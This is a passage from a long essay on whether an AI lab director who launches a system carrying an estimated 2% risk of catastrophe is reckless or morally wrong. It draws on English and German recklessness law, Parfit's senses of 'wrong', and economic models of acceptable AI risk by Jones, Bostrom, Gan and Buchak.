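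The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an archer has missed before and knows that even very good archers sometimes do. Williams says that a skilled person may be convinced of his skill and still know that on rare occasions it may fail him. The archer believes that the risk is small, as Shimmen did, whereas Strong, if his testimony was true, had never seen the ceremony fail and thought it could not. He did know that knives kill people who have no master to protect them, but this was knowledge of only the abstract risk.

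The evidence gave Gabrielli a better argument. Just before the stabbing, Goings objected, "No, father", and Strong told him it would be all right. Strong's reply may show that he understood what Goings was afraid of, but a man who was sure of his powers might also have said it to calm a nervous recruit. The majority decided only that a reasonable jury could have believed Strong, and left the next jury to decide whether to believe him.

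### Trusting that the harm will not happen

In the English and American cases, a defendant who thinks the risk is small is in a much worse position than one who thinks there is none. German law has no general category of recklessness, and instead distinguishes mainly between two attitudes among people who foresee a possible death. A person who accepts that possibility, or at least reconciles himself to it for the sake of what he wants, acts with conditional intent and can be guilty of murder and imprisoned for life. A person who seriously trusts that the death will not happen acts with conscious negligence and is normally guilty at most of negligent homicide, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

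This kind of trust differs from believing that there is no risk. A driver who overtakes on a bend knows that something might be coming, but may seriously trust that nothing is. He would probably be reckless in England, but could be consciously negligent in Germany.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest ordinary criminal court, explained what acceptance means in the leather-strap case of 1955. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They first considered choking him unconscious with a leather strap, but realised that this might kill him and decided to knock him out with a sandbag instead. When they attacked him, the sandbag burst, so they strangled him with the strap. When they later saw that he might be dead, they tried to revive him.

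The robbers clearly did not want him to die. They had chosen the sandbag to avoid killing him, and their attempt to revive him suggests that they were dismayed. The court nevertheless upheld their convictions for murder. It said that, in law, a person can approve of a result he finds highly unwelcome if he would rather accept it than give up his aim. The precaution counted in the robbers' favour only while they kept to it. When the sandbag failed, they used the method they had rejected as too dangerous, so it was hard to believe that they trusted the man would survive.

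The director could be in a similar position if she had written that her laboratory would not launch a system unless it passed a certain safety test, because launching it otherwise would be too dangerous. If the system failed the test and she launched it anyway, the rule would be evidence against her, however sincerely she had adopted it.

A series of rulings about a street race in Berlin shows how German courts decide whether a person's trust was genuine. In February 2016 two men raced through the city centre at night, ignoring red lights. One of them, driving at 160 km/h or more, hit a car that was crossing on green and killed its 69-year-old driver. A Berlin court convicted both men of murder, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in 2018. The trial judges had found that the men accepted a death when they entered the junction. By then neither man could have avoided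 the crash, and the judges had not established that they accepted a death any earlier.

The Federal Court also thought the trial judges had not properly considered the danger to the racers themselves. A driver who expects a crash to kill him has a strong reason to trust that he will not crash. The trial judges had answered that people feel safe in powerful cars, but the Federal Court saw no evidence for this general claim.

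At a second trial the judges looked more closely at the particular collision. They found that the driver who hit the car had foreseen a crash with someone coming from the side and had thought it would pose little danger to himself. Concern for his own safety therefore gave him little reason to trust that it wouldn't happen. In 2020 the Federal Court upheld his murder conviction but overturned the other man's, because the evidence did not show that the two had jointly accepted a killing. A third trial ended in that man's conviction for attempted murder, which the Federal Court upheld in January 2022. In December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the first driver's complaint that his conviction was unconstitutional.

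The director would share the danger with everyone else, which is some evidence that she trusted her system not to cause a catastrophe. A 98% chance of safety also gives her more reason for trust than a driver has when he races through a red light. But she has told herself that the benefits would be worth a 2% chance of mass death, and a prosecutor would say that this is what reconciling oneself to a result means. Her lawyers could answer that she accepted the chance without accepting the deaths. A German court could reasonably decide either way, and her sincerity would help her only if she sincerely trusted that nobody would die.

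### From 10% to 2%

The director might say that cutting the risk from 10% to 2% "dealt with" the danger, which could mean that no risk remains, that the remaining risk is negligible, or that it is acceptable.

If she honestly believed that the safeguards had removed all risk, she would not be reckless in England or in New York. She would have to defend herself against a charge of negligence, and her case would be much like Strong's. Jurors would want evidence of this belief beyond her own word. She could not have believed this, however, because she herself estimated the risk at 2%.

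She might say instead that the remaining risk was negligible. Davies thinks that in most cases, including *Shimmen*, only a belief that there is no risk will be enough in practice, because nobody should run even a small risk with other people's property for no good reason. Williams would allow more risk when an act has some value, though he thinks the allowance need only be very small. How small should depend on how serious the possible harm is, as it did in *People v. Hall*. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of one death, and the director's 2% is 20,000 times that probability.

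She also could not reach a negligible figure simply by saying she believes the safeguards work. Suppose she thinks they either remove the danger completely or fail and leave the original 10% risk. If she is 80% sure they work, the residual risk is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, the same as before. To reduce it to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, supporting that much confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, which is more launches than she has run.

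That leaves the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, which she really believes and which a jury would judge for itself. Her safeguards still help her here because, by Duff's argument about the two kicks, a prosecutor could not accuse her of knowingly taking a 10% risk when she launched the system with them in place. She has to justify the 2%, and the jury can count her effort to reduce the danger in her favour. But the eight percentage points she removed do not offset the two she left. Shimmen aimed about 25 times further from the glass than he might have done, and he still put someone else's window at risk.

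## Whether wrongness depends on beliefs, evidence or facts

Courts examine what a defendant believed because they have to decide whether to punish her. A moral critic may first ask whether launching the system was wrong at all. Suppose the director believed the risk was 2%, the evidence she had supported an estimate of 15%, and the launch caused no harm. We could reach different verdicts by judging the launch on her belief, her evidence or the outcome, and philosophers disagree about which of these matters.

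### Three senses of "wrong"

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought "wrong" has three legitimate senses, relative to facts, beliefs and evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes the definitions from his book *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the person's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe were true.

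For example, a man snatches a baby's sweets and throws them away for his own amusement, not knowing that they contain a deadly poison. He acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, but he saves the baby's life, so he does nothing wrong in the fact-relative sense. A second, well-meaning man reads a label warning that the sweets are poisonous to infants, but fails to realize that they would harm the baby and lets the baby eat them. He acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, although he thinks he is doing no harm.

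When nobody can be certain what will happen, the relevant beliefs and evidence are about how likely each outcome is. Parfit's belief-relative sense covers only beliefs about facts. The director's opinion that new cures are worth a 2% risk of mass death is a judgement about values, so holding it doesn't make the launch right even in that sense.

### A safe drug and two gambles

In a case the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor called Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

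The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calculates each drug's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Let a complete cure be worth 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −100. If drug A is certain to bring a partial cure, its expected value is 90. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100), or 0, so Jill should prescribe drug A.

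These figures favor the gambles, because they make John's death only as bad as curing his rash is good. Even so, B would be the better choice only if Jill were more than 95% sure that it was the cure. If his death counted as −10,000, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, but she can't follow that advice because she doesn't know which one it is. She also can't approximate it by choosing the drug most likely to be right in this sense, because B and C each have a 50% chance. Drug A has no chance, since one of the other two is certainly better.

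The director may have an option like drug A, such as releasing a weaker system that would bring some of the cures at much less risk. That might be what she ought to do even if she were certain that it was not in fact the best option.

### Doing wrong without deserving blame

The philosopher Peter Graham gives a qualified defence of the fact-relative view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Chen is about to flip a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch only works the light, but somebody has wired it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham argues that flipping the switch is wrong, and that the many people who disagree are confusing wrongness with blame. He compares Chen to someone who mistakenly takes a jacket identical to his own from a cloakroom. That person violates the owner's rights, even though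 nobody should be angry with him. Chen's act is wrong in the same way, with far worse results. Graham also thinks Chen would deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, because as far as she knew she was refusing to help when it would have been easy.

Graham also thinks the fact-relative view can guide people who are uncertain. Someone who cares only about her own well-being might think it consists of pleasure. That theory is not about her beliefs or evidence, but she can use it by estimating how much pleasure each option might bring and how probable it is. Jill can do the same with the possible wrongness of each treatment. Critics may object that she is then relying on a theory of decision-making as well as a moral theory. Graham replies that applying any moral theory requires some reasoning, such as deductive logic.

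Michael Zimmerman defends the evidence-relative view by considering what a morally conscientious person would do. A conscientious Jill, who wants above all to avoid acting wrongly, would prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that prescribing it is wrong in the fact-relative sense. If that were the kind of wrongness conscientious people try to avoid, she would be deliberately doing what she knew to be wrong.

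Graham replies in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* that a conscientious person cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than slight ones. One could measure how wrong each treatment is by how far it falls short of the best available result. Drug A falls short by 10. Drug B falls short by 200 if it kills John and by nothing if it cures him, so its expected shortfall is 100. Jill therefore does better to give drug A, which is certain to be slightly wrong, than to risk a terrible wrong with drug B.

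This reply shows that Jill could hold the fact-relative view and still treat John sensibly. But she would have to decide by the probabilities rather than by which act is wrong, and the act she should choose would itself count as wrong. The word would be even less useful in a charge of recklessness. A motorist who speeds through a crowd and happens not to hurt or frighten anyone has done no wrong in the fact-relative sense, even though the main complaint about him is that he took the risk.

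The way people ask for and give advice also supports the fact-relative view. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Graham lists among its defenders, thought that someone who asks what he ought to do wants his adviser to find out the facts, not merely to study his beliefs. An electrician who knows about the bomb would shout at Chen that she mustn't touch the switch, even though nothing in Chen's beliefs or evidence counts against touching it.

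Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, argues that the other two views can explain such advice equally well. One explanation is that the shout gives Chen new evidence, so once she has heard it, flipping the switch would be wrong in all three senses. On this account, the electrician's warning was not quite true when he began to speak, but that is much less odd than telling Jill that the only safe treatment is wrong.

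The fact-relative view explains why the owner of the jacket is entitled to have it back, which the other views may not. Similarly, if the director took every reasonable care and her system still killed people, the victims' families might have a claim on her even though she deserved no blame.

### Careless doctors and callous ones

A person's beliefs can also differ from what their evidence supports. Suppose Jill has a report that identifies drug B as the poison, but she reads it carelessly, concludes that B is the cure, and prescribes it to John. She acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, though not in the belief-relative sense.

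Zimmerman objects more broadly that if people act rightly whenever they do what they think best, then even those with horrendous moral beliefs act rightly by following them. Spelman, who defends a belief-relative view, accepts this, conceding that on his view Hitler's order to commit genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was for the best. Parfit's narrower definition avoids this result because it takes only the person's factual beliefs as given.

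Spelman also argues against relying on evidence. Philosophers often abandon the fact-relative view because it implies that taking an unreasonable risk isn't wrong if it turns out well, and he thinks the same reasoning should lead them to judge wrongness by belief rather than evidence. Suppose the report clearly identifies drug B as the cure, but Jill misreads it and thinks B is as likely to kill John as to cure him. She prescribes it anyway because she is curious what will happen. Her evidence supported prescribing B, but she was still gambling with John's life.

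The careless Jill acts wrongly by an evidence-relative standard, and the callous Jill acts wrongly by a belief-relative one. The law similarly distinguishes negligence from recklessness, and a moral critic also has good reason to keep both standards.

### How large a risk did she take?

A critic who says that the director took a 15% risk has to explain why 15% is the right figure. As Holmes saw, any figure between 0% and 100% depends on limited information.

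The criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that the only non-arbitrary measure of risk is the actor's own estimate. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, quotes their example of a man who tests gravity by dropping a bowling ball off a roof. He believes he is putting people below in extreme danger. His companion thinks the risk is even greater, the doorman would put it slightly lower, and a window washer can see that hardly anybody is there. Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to choose one of these three observers' views as the "objective" risk, so they judge the man by what he believed.

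On their view, the director who believes the risk is 2% takes a 2% risk, whatever the papers on her desk show. But they do not let her decide whether that risk is worth taking. According to Simons, they ask whether she weighed the danger against her reasons in a way that grossly deviated from what a reasonable person would have done. This surprises him, because they dismiss the reasonable person standard as arbitrary when the question is whether someone should have noticed a danger. He admits that using a vague standard to limit criminal liability is less troubling than using one to extend it.

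Another difficulty Simons points out is that many people don't understand probability. He imagines a driver who runs a red light believing that she has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and that a pedestrian she hits has a 20% chance of serious injury. The chance of seriously injuring someone is 2%, but if she wrongly adds the figures, she will think it is 30%. The director could make the same mistake if she thought her system had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe without safeguards, and that the safeguards had a 20% chance of failing completely. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, a director who added would take a risk 15 times as large as one who multiplied, though they had the same evidence and launched the same system.

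They could reply that the director who added was willing to launch at 30%, which is a serious criticism of her. But her willingness to endanger people does not make her system more dangerous than the other director's.

Simons thinks Alexander and Ferzan overlook an obvious alternative, the risk that a reasonable person in the actor's position would perceive. Stark reports a more exact version from the philosopher John Oberdiek, in which the relevant risk is the gravest probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand from the evidence available to the actor. This rules out the window washer's estimate, because the man on the roof could not see what the window washer saw. Reasonable people could still disagree about the risk, but if reviewers could reasonably estimate anything from 8% to 15% from the director's files, the word "gravest" suggests that the relevant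 risk is 15%.

### Whether recklessness requires a reasonable belief in danger

Stark thinks a person should normally count as reckless only if she reasonably believes she is endangering somebody. He develops the argument from an English case about Parker, a lodger in a semi-detached council house. While the tenant was out, Parker set fire to her sofa, hoping that the council would rehome her. In Stark's version, Parker believed that the neighbours in the adjoining house might be at home. They were out, so Parker argued that he had not endangered anyone's life.

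Stark would still convict Parker. If there was a 10% chance that the neighbours were at home, and a 50% chance that the fire would kill them if they were, Parker took a 5% risk of killing them. Stark compares him with Barker, an invented arsonist who sets the same fire with the same beliefs while her neighbours are at home. Parker and Barker made equally bad choices and differed only in their luck.

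Stark finds it harder to judge the law professor who took his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, wrongly believing that violence in Ramallah, about 63 km away, threatened them. If a reasonable parent could have thought the violence might spread, the professor was lucky in the same way as Parker, and Stark sees good reason to punish him. If nobody with ordinary intelligence and a basic knowledge of the world would have thought so, Stark would acquit him.

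Alexander and Ferzan would find the professor culpable either way, because he chose to expose his children to what he believed was a serious danger for the sake of a conference. Stark admits that acquitting such people sacrifices a little justice, but he thinks the criminal law has good reasons to do so. Otherwise the police could investigate any harmless act in case the person had privately thought it dangerous. He also doesn't think it matters much that "reasonable" is vague, since his requirement would only acquit people whom Alexander and Ferzan would convict.

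These are good reasons to restrain the state, but weaker reasons for a moral critic to hold back. The children's other parent could be just as angry with the professor after learning how far Tel Aviv is from Ramallah.

Stark makes an exception for some people who exaggerate a real danger. Carrie drives past a school at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone, believing the children are outside on their break, though they are obviously in class. Her estimate of the risk is unreasonably high, but driving at that speed could be unjustifiable even on a reasonable estimate. If so, she is reckless about the lower risk.

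Stark's requirement makes no difference to a director who underestimates the danger, because Stark would already consider her at most negligent about the larger risk. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish her even for negligence.

### The director's belief, evidence and outcome

The table below shows how the three senses of "wrong" apply to the director. It assumes that her benefits would justify a 2% risk of catastrophe but not a 15% risk, that they occur whenever there is no catastrophe, and that no rival is involved.

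| Risk she believes in | Risk her evidence supports | Outcome | Belief-relative | Evidence-relative | Fact-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Safe | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| 2% | 2% | Catastrophe | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| 2% | 15% | Safe | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| 2% | 15% | Catastrophe | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 15% | 2% | Safe | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
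| 15% | 2% | Catastrophe | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| 15% | 15% | Safe | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| 15% | 15% | Catastrophe | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Under Alexander and Ferzan's approach, she could be reckless whenever she believes the risk is 15%. Stark would call her reckless only when her evidence supports that belief. Otherwise, it would be reasonable to believe the risk is 2%, and under the table's assumptions she could justify taking that risk.

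The outcome doesn't affect the verdicts in the evidence-relative column. If a hundred directors launched independent systems when their evidence supported a 15% risk of catastrophe, all of them would have acted wrongly, even though about 85 of the launches would be safe. If their evidence supported a 2% risk, none would have acted wrongly, even though about two launches would end in catastrophe.

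If an outside observer thought before the launch that the risk was equally likely to be 2% or 15%, a safe launch should lower the probability they assign to the 15% figure only from 50% to about 46%. A catastrophe would be a much stronger reason to re-examine the director's files, but if her launch was wrong, it was wrong because of the evidence already in them.

The table assumes that a 2% risk is acceptable. If it is not, every entry in the belief-relative and evidence-relative columns becomes "wrong". Her honesty about the size of the danger would then make no difference, because even the risk she admitted was too large.

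### Evidence she had and evidence she could have obtained

"The evidence" is ambiguous. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes between what is wrong given the evidence available and what is wrong given the evidence available to the person acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one might instead use the evidence of whoever is judging the act. Using the judges' evidence would be unfair to the director if they were historians who had studied the wreckage for twenty years, because their standard would be close to the fact-relative one.

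Counting only the evidence a person had doesn't always let her escape blame by not looking for more, because that evidence can show that she ought to look. Suppose a laboratory down the corridor could tell Jill within an hour which drug is the cure. Without the result, prescribing drug A is still better than risking B or C, but it would be better still to order the test and then prescribe the cure. She should wait if an hour's delay lowers the value of the outcome by less than 10 on the earlier scale.

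The director can reason in the same way. If her 2% estimate comes from a 20% chance that the safeguards fail and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do, then most of her uncertainty is about the safeguards. An evaluation that would catch nine out of ten such failures would reduce the risk to 0.2%, provided that she cancelled the launch if it found one. If the evaluation took six months, skipping it would mean running an extra 1.8% risk of mass death to have her system half a year sooner. She can work this out from what she already knows, so launching immediately could be wrong on her evidence even if the evaluation would have found nothing.

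The same reasoning applies if she tells her staff to stop sending her worrying test results. She will have less evidence of danger on launch day, but when she gave the order she had evidence that she might be hiding something important from herself. Spelman's belief-relative view is more lenient, because he accepts that someone with no beliefs about what is best has no moral obligations.

The director can't obtain some evidence, however conscientious she is. If a rival has discovered a flaw that also affects her system and kept it secret, she does nothing wrong by failing to take it into account. It is harder to say what she should have known about her own laboratory. Suppose an engineer reported the flaw in an email to a manager, who never passed it on. The director could have had that evidence if she had set up a reliable way for engineers to report dangers to her. Whether her ignorance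 counts against her depends on whether she had reason to think, when she organised the laboratory, that such warnings might get lost.

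## Calculations that weigh the benefits of AI against catastrophe

Whether the director was right to launch depends largely on whether her system's benefits could justify a 2% risk of catastrophe. Several economists and philosophers have built models to answer such questions. The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from zero to near-certain extinction, depending on how much people gain from becoming richer, whether AI would also lengthen their lives, and whose interests count.

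### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that would make consumption grow by 10% a year but would also have a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it.

To compare growth with deaths, Jones values a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly six. Running the AI for a year therefore brings an expected loss worth about 6% of annual consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%. As people grow richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

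How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which relates well-being to consumption. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption *c* has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a survival probability of e^(−0.4), or 67%. On these assumptions, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

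Well-being may level off faster than log utility implies. Jones represents this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, which is 1 for log utility. With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*. On this scale, death scores 0, life today scores 6, and even unlimited wealth would score only 7. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. Society should therefore run the AI for about four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

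The director faces a single launch, which is closer to Jones's second model. The whole risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI, and the benefits follow if it survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The future also loses 1% of its weight each year through impatience (adjusted for births), so the total discount rate is 2%. With γ = 2, the value of the future is 7 divided by the discount rate, minus 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the growth rate:

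- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Adopting the AI is worthwhile if 341.7 times the chance of survival exceeds 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

AI might also cure diseases. If it halved mortality to 0.5% a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years and the discount rate would fall to 1.5%. The value of the future with AI would then be 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the highest acceptable risk would jump to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are in the same units as the risk of extinction, whereas extra consumption soon runs into the ceiling of 7. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each of Jones's cases:

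| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Suppose the director's catastrophe would kill everyone. With γ = 2, her 2% risk is acceptable even if her system does nothing for health, as long as AI raises growth from 2% to at least about 3.4%. With γ = 3, her risk is just over the limit. But if her system would halve mortality, even a 15% risk would be acceptable at either value. Her case may therefore depend mostly on her medical forecasts.

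Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the improvement counts over many more future years.

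Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Under these models, a launch with a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people would be no worse than one certain to kill 160 million. Jones acknowledges that many people would treat the two differently, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

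### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher limits. He thinks launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist.

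In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the inputs. It would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, or to about 44% if future years counted for 3% less with each year of delay, as they do in some of Bostrom's later models.

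In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want besides their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of people on Earth, though he would not require everyone to agree.

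In the replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit similarly objects to the surgery analogy. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but in Bostrom's model a planner decides for him by adding up years of life. The director is in the position of the surgeon. A surgeon who operated on strangers without asking could not defend himself just by showing that the operation had good odds.

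Another commenter argues that Bostrom's choice of ethical framework guarantees his answer, because if only existing people matter and only AI can save them from ageing, it easily follows that they should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this framework as a complete view, but that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible one. Others point out that AI might leave people in conditions worse than death, or that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

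His paper is therefore weak support for anyone who wants to launch a dangerous system. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in a preface to the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### How long to wait

The director could also delay her launch to make her system safer, an option that Bostrom's later models include. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work saves more people from catastrophe than die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year, the best choice under his formula is to wait just under nine years and launch at a risk of 32%.

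That result probably overstates the harm of waiting. The model gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive are not yet old. So the first few years of delay would lead to about a third as many deaths as the model assumes.

If six months of testing and repairs would cut the director's risk from 2% to 0.2%, she ought to wait, even on assumptions that favour speed. At Bostrom's high death rate, about 1.2% of people would die in that time, which is less than the 1.8 percentage points of risk she would remove. Comparing an immediate launch only with never launching would leave out her best option, which is to launch after the six months of work.

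In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan shows how much the value of delay depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan imagines a laboratory that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to finish within 30 months so that a rival does not overtake it. Without new safety research, its final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, it could halve that risk every 2.9 months and would need at least 17 months to meet the ceiling. If the research were half as productive, the laboratory would need 34 months and could not keep both promises.

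The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, one cautious policy would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research were only just productive enough for that policy to work. The policy would reduce the value customers receive over five years by 13%. Gan does not convert the risk and the lost value into a common measure, so the reader still has to decide how much risk that value is worth.

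### Whose attitude to risk counts

How much risk a person should accept from AI depends on their circumstances. With γ = 2, an American who consumes at least 57% more than average should refuse to run Jones's AI for even a year, while a poorer person has more to gain from growth. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. The director therefore needs to justify applying her own attitude to risk to everyone else.

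*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), separates a person's attitude to risk from how she values the outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. A cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. In Jones's example with γ = 2, the future is worth 325 without AI, 341.7 if AI succeeds and 0 if everyone dies. If the chance of success is 98%, someone who gives success a weight of 98% values the launch at 334.8, more than the 325 without AI, and should go ahead. A more cautious person might cube the probability, giving success a weight of 94.1%. She values the launch at 321.6, less than 325, and should refuse, although she agrees with the first person about all the outcomes and probabilities.

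Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that we should not simply use our own when we choose for somebody else. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself. But if you don't know how he feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should give him ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

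Her general rule is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless you know the other person's attitude. It does not matter that most people would take the gamble if a sizeable minority would not. By contrast, if you are buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate.

Buchak's rule would hold the director to a stricter standard than Häggström's requirement of majority consent. It would still allow some risks, because some attitudes are too cautious to be reasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of a car accident. But if it is reasonable to weigh success as the second person in the example does, the director should not launch for growth alone.

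*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) objects that Buchak does not justify favouring caution. She thinks no reasonable person could blame you for being too cautious on their behalf, but your acquaintance might well complain if he had a spasm and you withheld the heat that would have cured it. The article also discusses the philosopher Hecht's argument that you may gamble on behalf of a vulnerable person if doing so gives him a chance of a minimally decent life. A dying patient might make the same argument about the director's cures.

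Buchak (2026) continues to link choosing for another person with distributing benefits and burdens among people. When choosing for an acquaintance, one might protect the person he would be if things went badly, just as one might give priority to the worst-off member of a group. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* replies that this reasoning seems to favour caution even when the acquaintance has said he wants to gamble, which Buchak does not accept.

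The case for caution is stronger for the director than for someone choosing between ice and heat. If she is too cautious, she can usually launch later, although some people will die before she does. But nobody can undo the catastrophe that follows if she is too bold, and its victims will include people who would reasonably have refused the gamble.

It is less clear how to extend the rule to people who do not exist yet. Some philosophers have argued that caution on behalf of future people weakens the case for preventing extinction, because humanity's survival also carries serious risks. Andreas Mogensen denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution when we choose for future generations, partly because he finds no known way of combining their attitudes that would require it.

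### What a calculation adds to a defence

If the director had made a calculation like Jones's before launching, her lawyers could show jurors exactly how she weighed the benefits against the danger. Jurors could change her growth forecast or discount rate and see whether the launch still looked worthwhile. The calculation would be some evidence that she took the danger seriously, though Viscusi's mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing lives against costs.

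Writing a calculation down also allows people to find mistakes in it. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's work to the question of when society should pause AI. In August 2025 Houlden added a warning that the code for the optimal pauses had contained an error, and that the corrected code showed pausing to be worthwhile in some cases. If the director had rejected a pause only because she felt it wasn't worthwhile, nobody could have found such an error in her reasoning.

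The director's lawyers might also use Jones's table to argue that her weighing was not a gross deviation, since a 2% risk is acceptable in most of its cases. The prosecution could answer that Jones assumed the benefits to see what would follow, and offered no evidence that the director's system would provide them. The same formula would allow a 57% risk of extinction if γ were close to 1 and mortality were halved. She would still have to explain why she expected her system to halve mortality, why she chose that value of γ, and why people who would have chosen a higher one should bear the risk.

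## Whether an honest mistake about values excuses

Suppose the director is right that the risk is 2% and that the cures will come, but wrong to think the cures justify running that risk with everyone's lives. Criminal courts usually let the jury decide whether a risk was justified, so her sincerity would not save her from conviction. She might still deserve no moral blame, if people can be wrong about values as innocently as they can be wrong about facts.

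### No wrong, an excuse, or less blame

A man smashes his neighbour's window. If he did it to rescue a child from a fire, he has a justification and did nothing wrong. If somebody had slipped him a drug that destroyed his self-control, he did something wrong but has an excuse, so nobody should blame him. If he lost his temper because the neighbour had insulted his dying mother, he is to blame, but less than someone who breaks windows for fun.

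Whether an act is justified or only excused affects what other people may do. Anyone may help the man who is rescuing the child, but the neighbour may hold the drugged man back. If the director had weighed the benefits and risks correctly, other laboratories could follow her example. If she had only an excuse, a regulator could still stop her, and she could not offer the excuse beforehand as a reason to launch.

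### The argument that moral ignorance excuses

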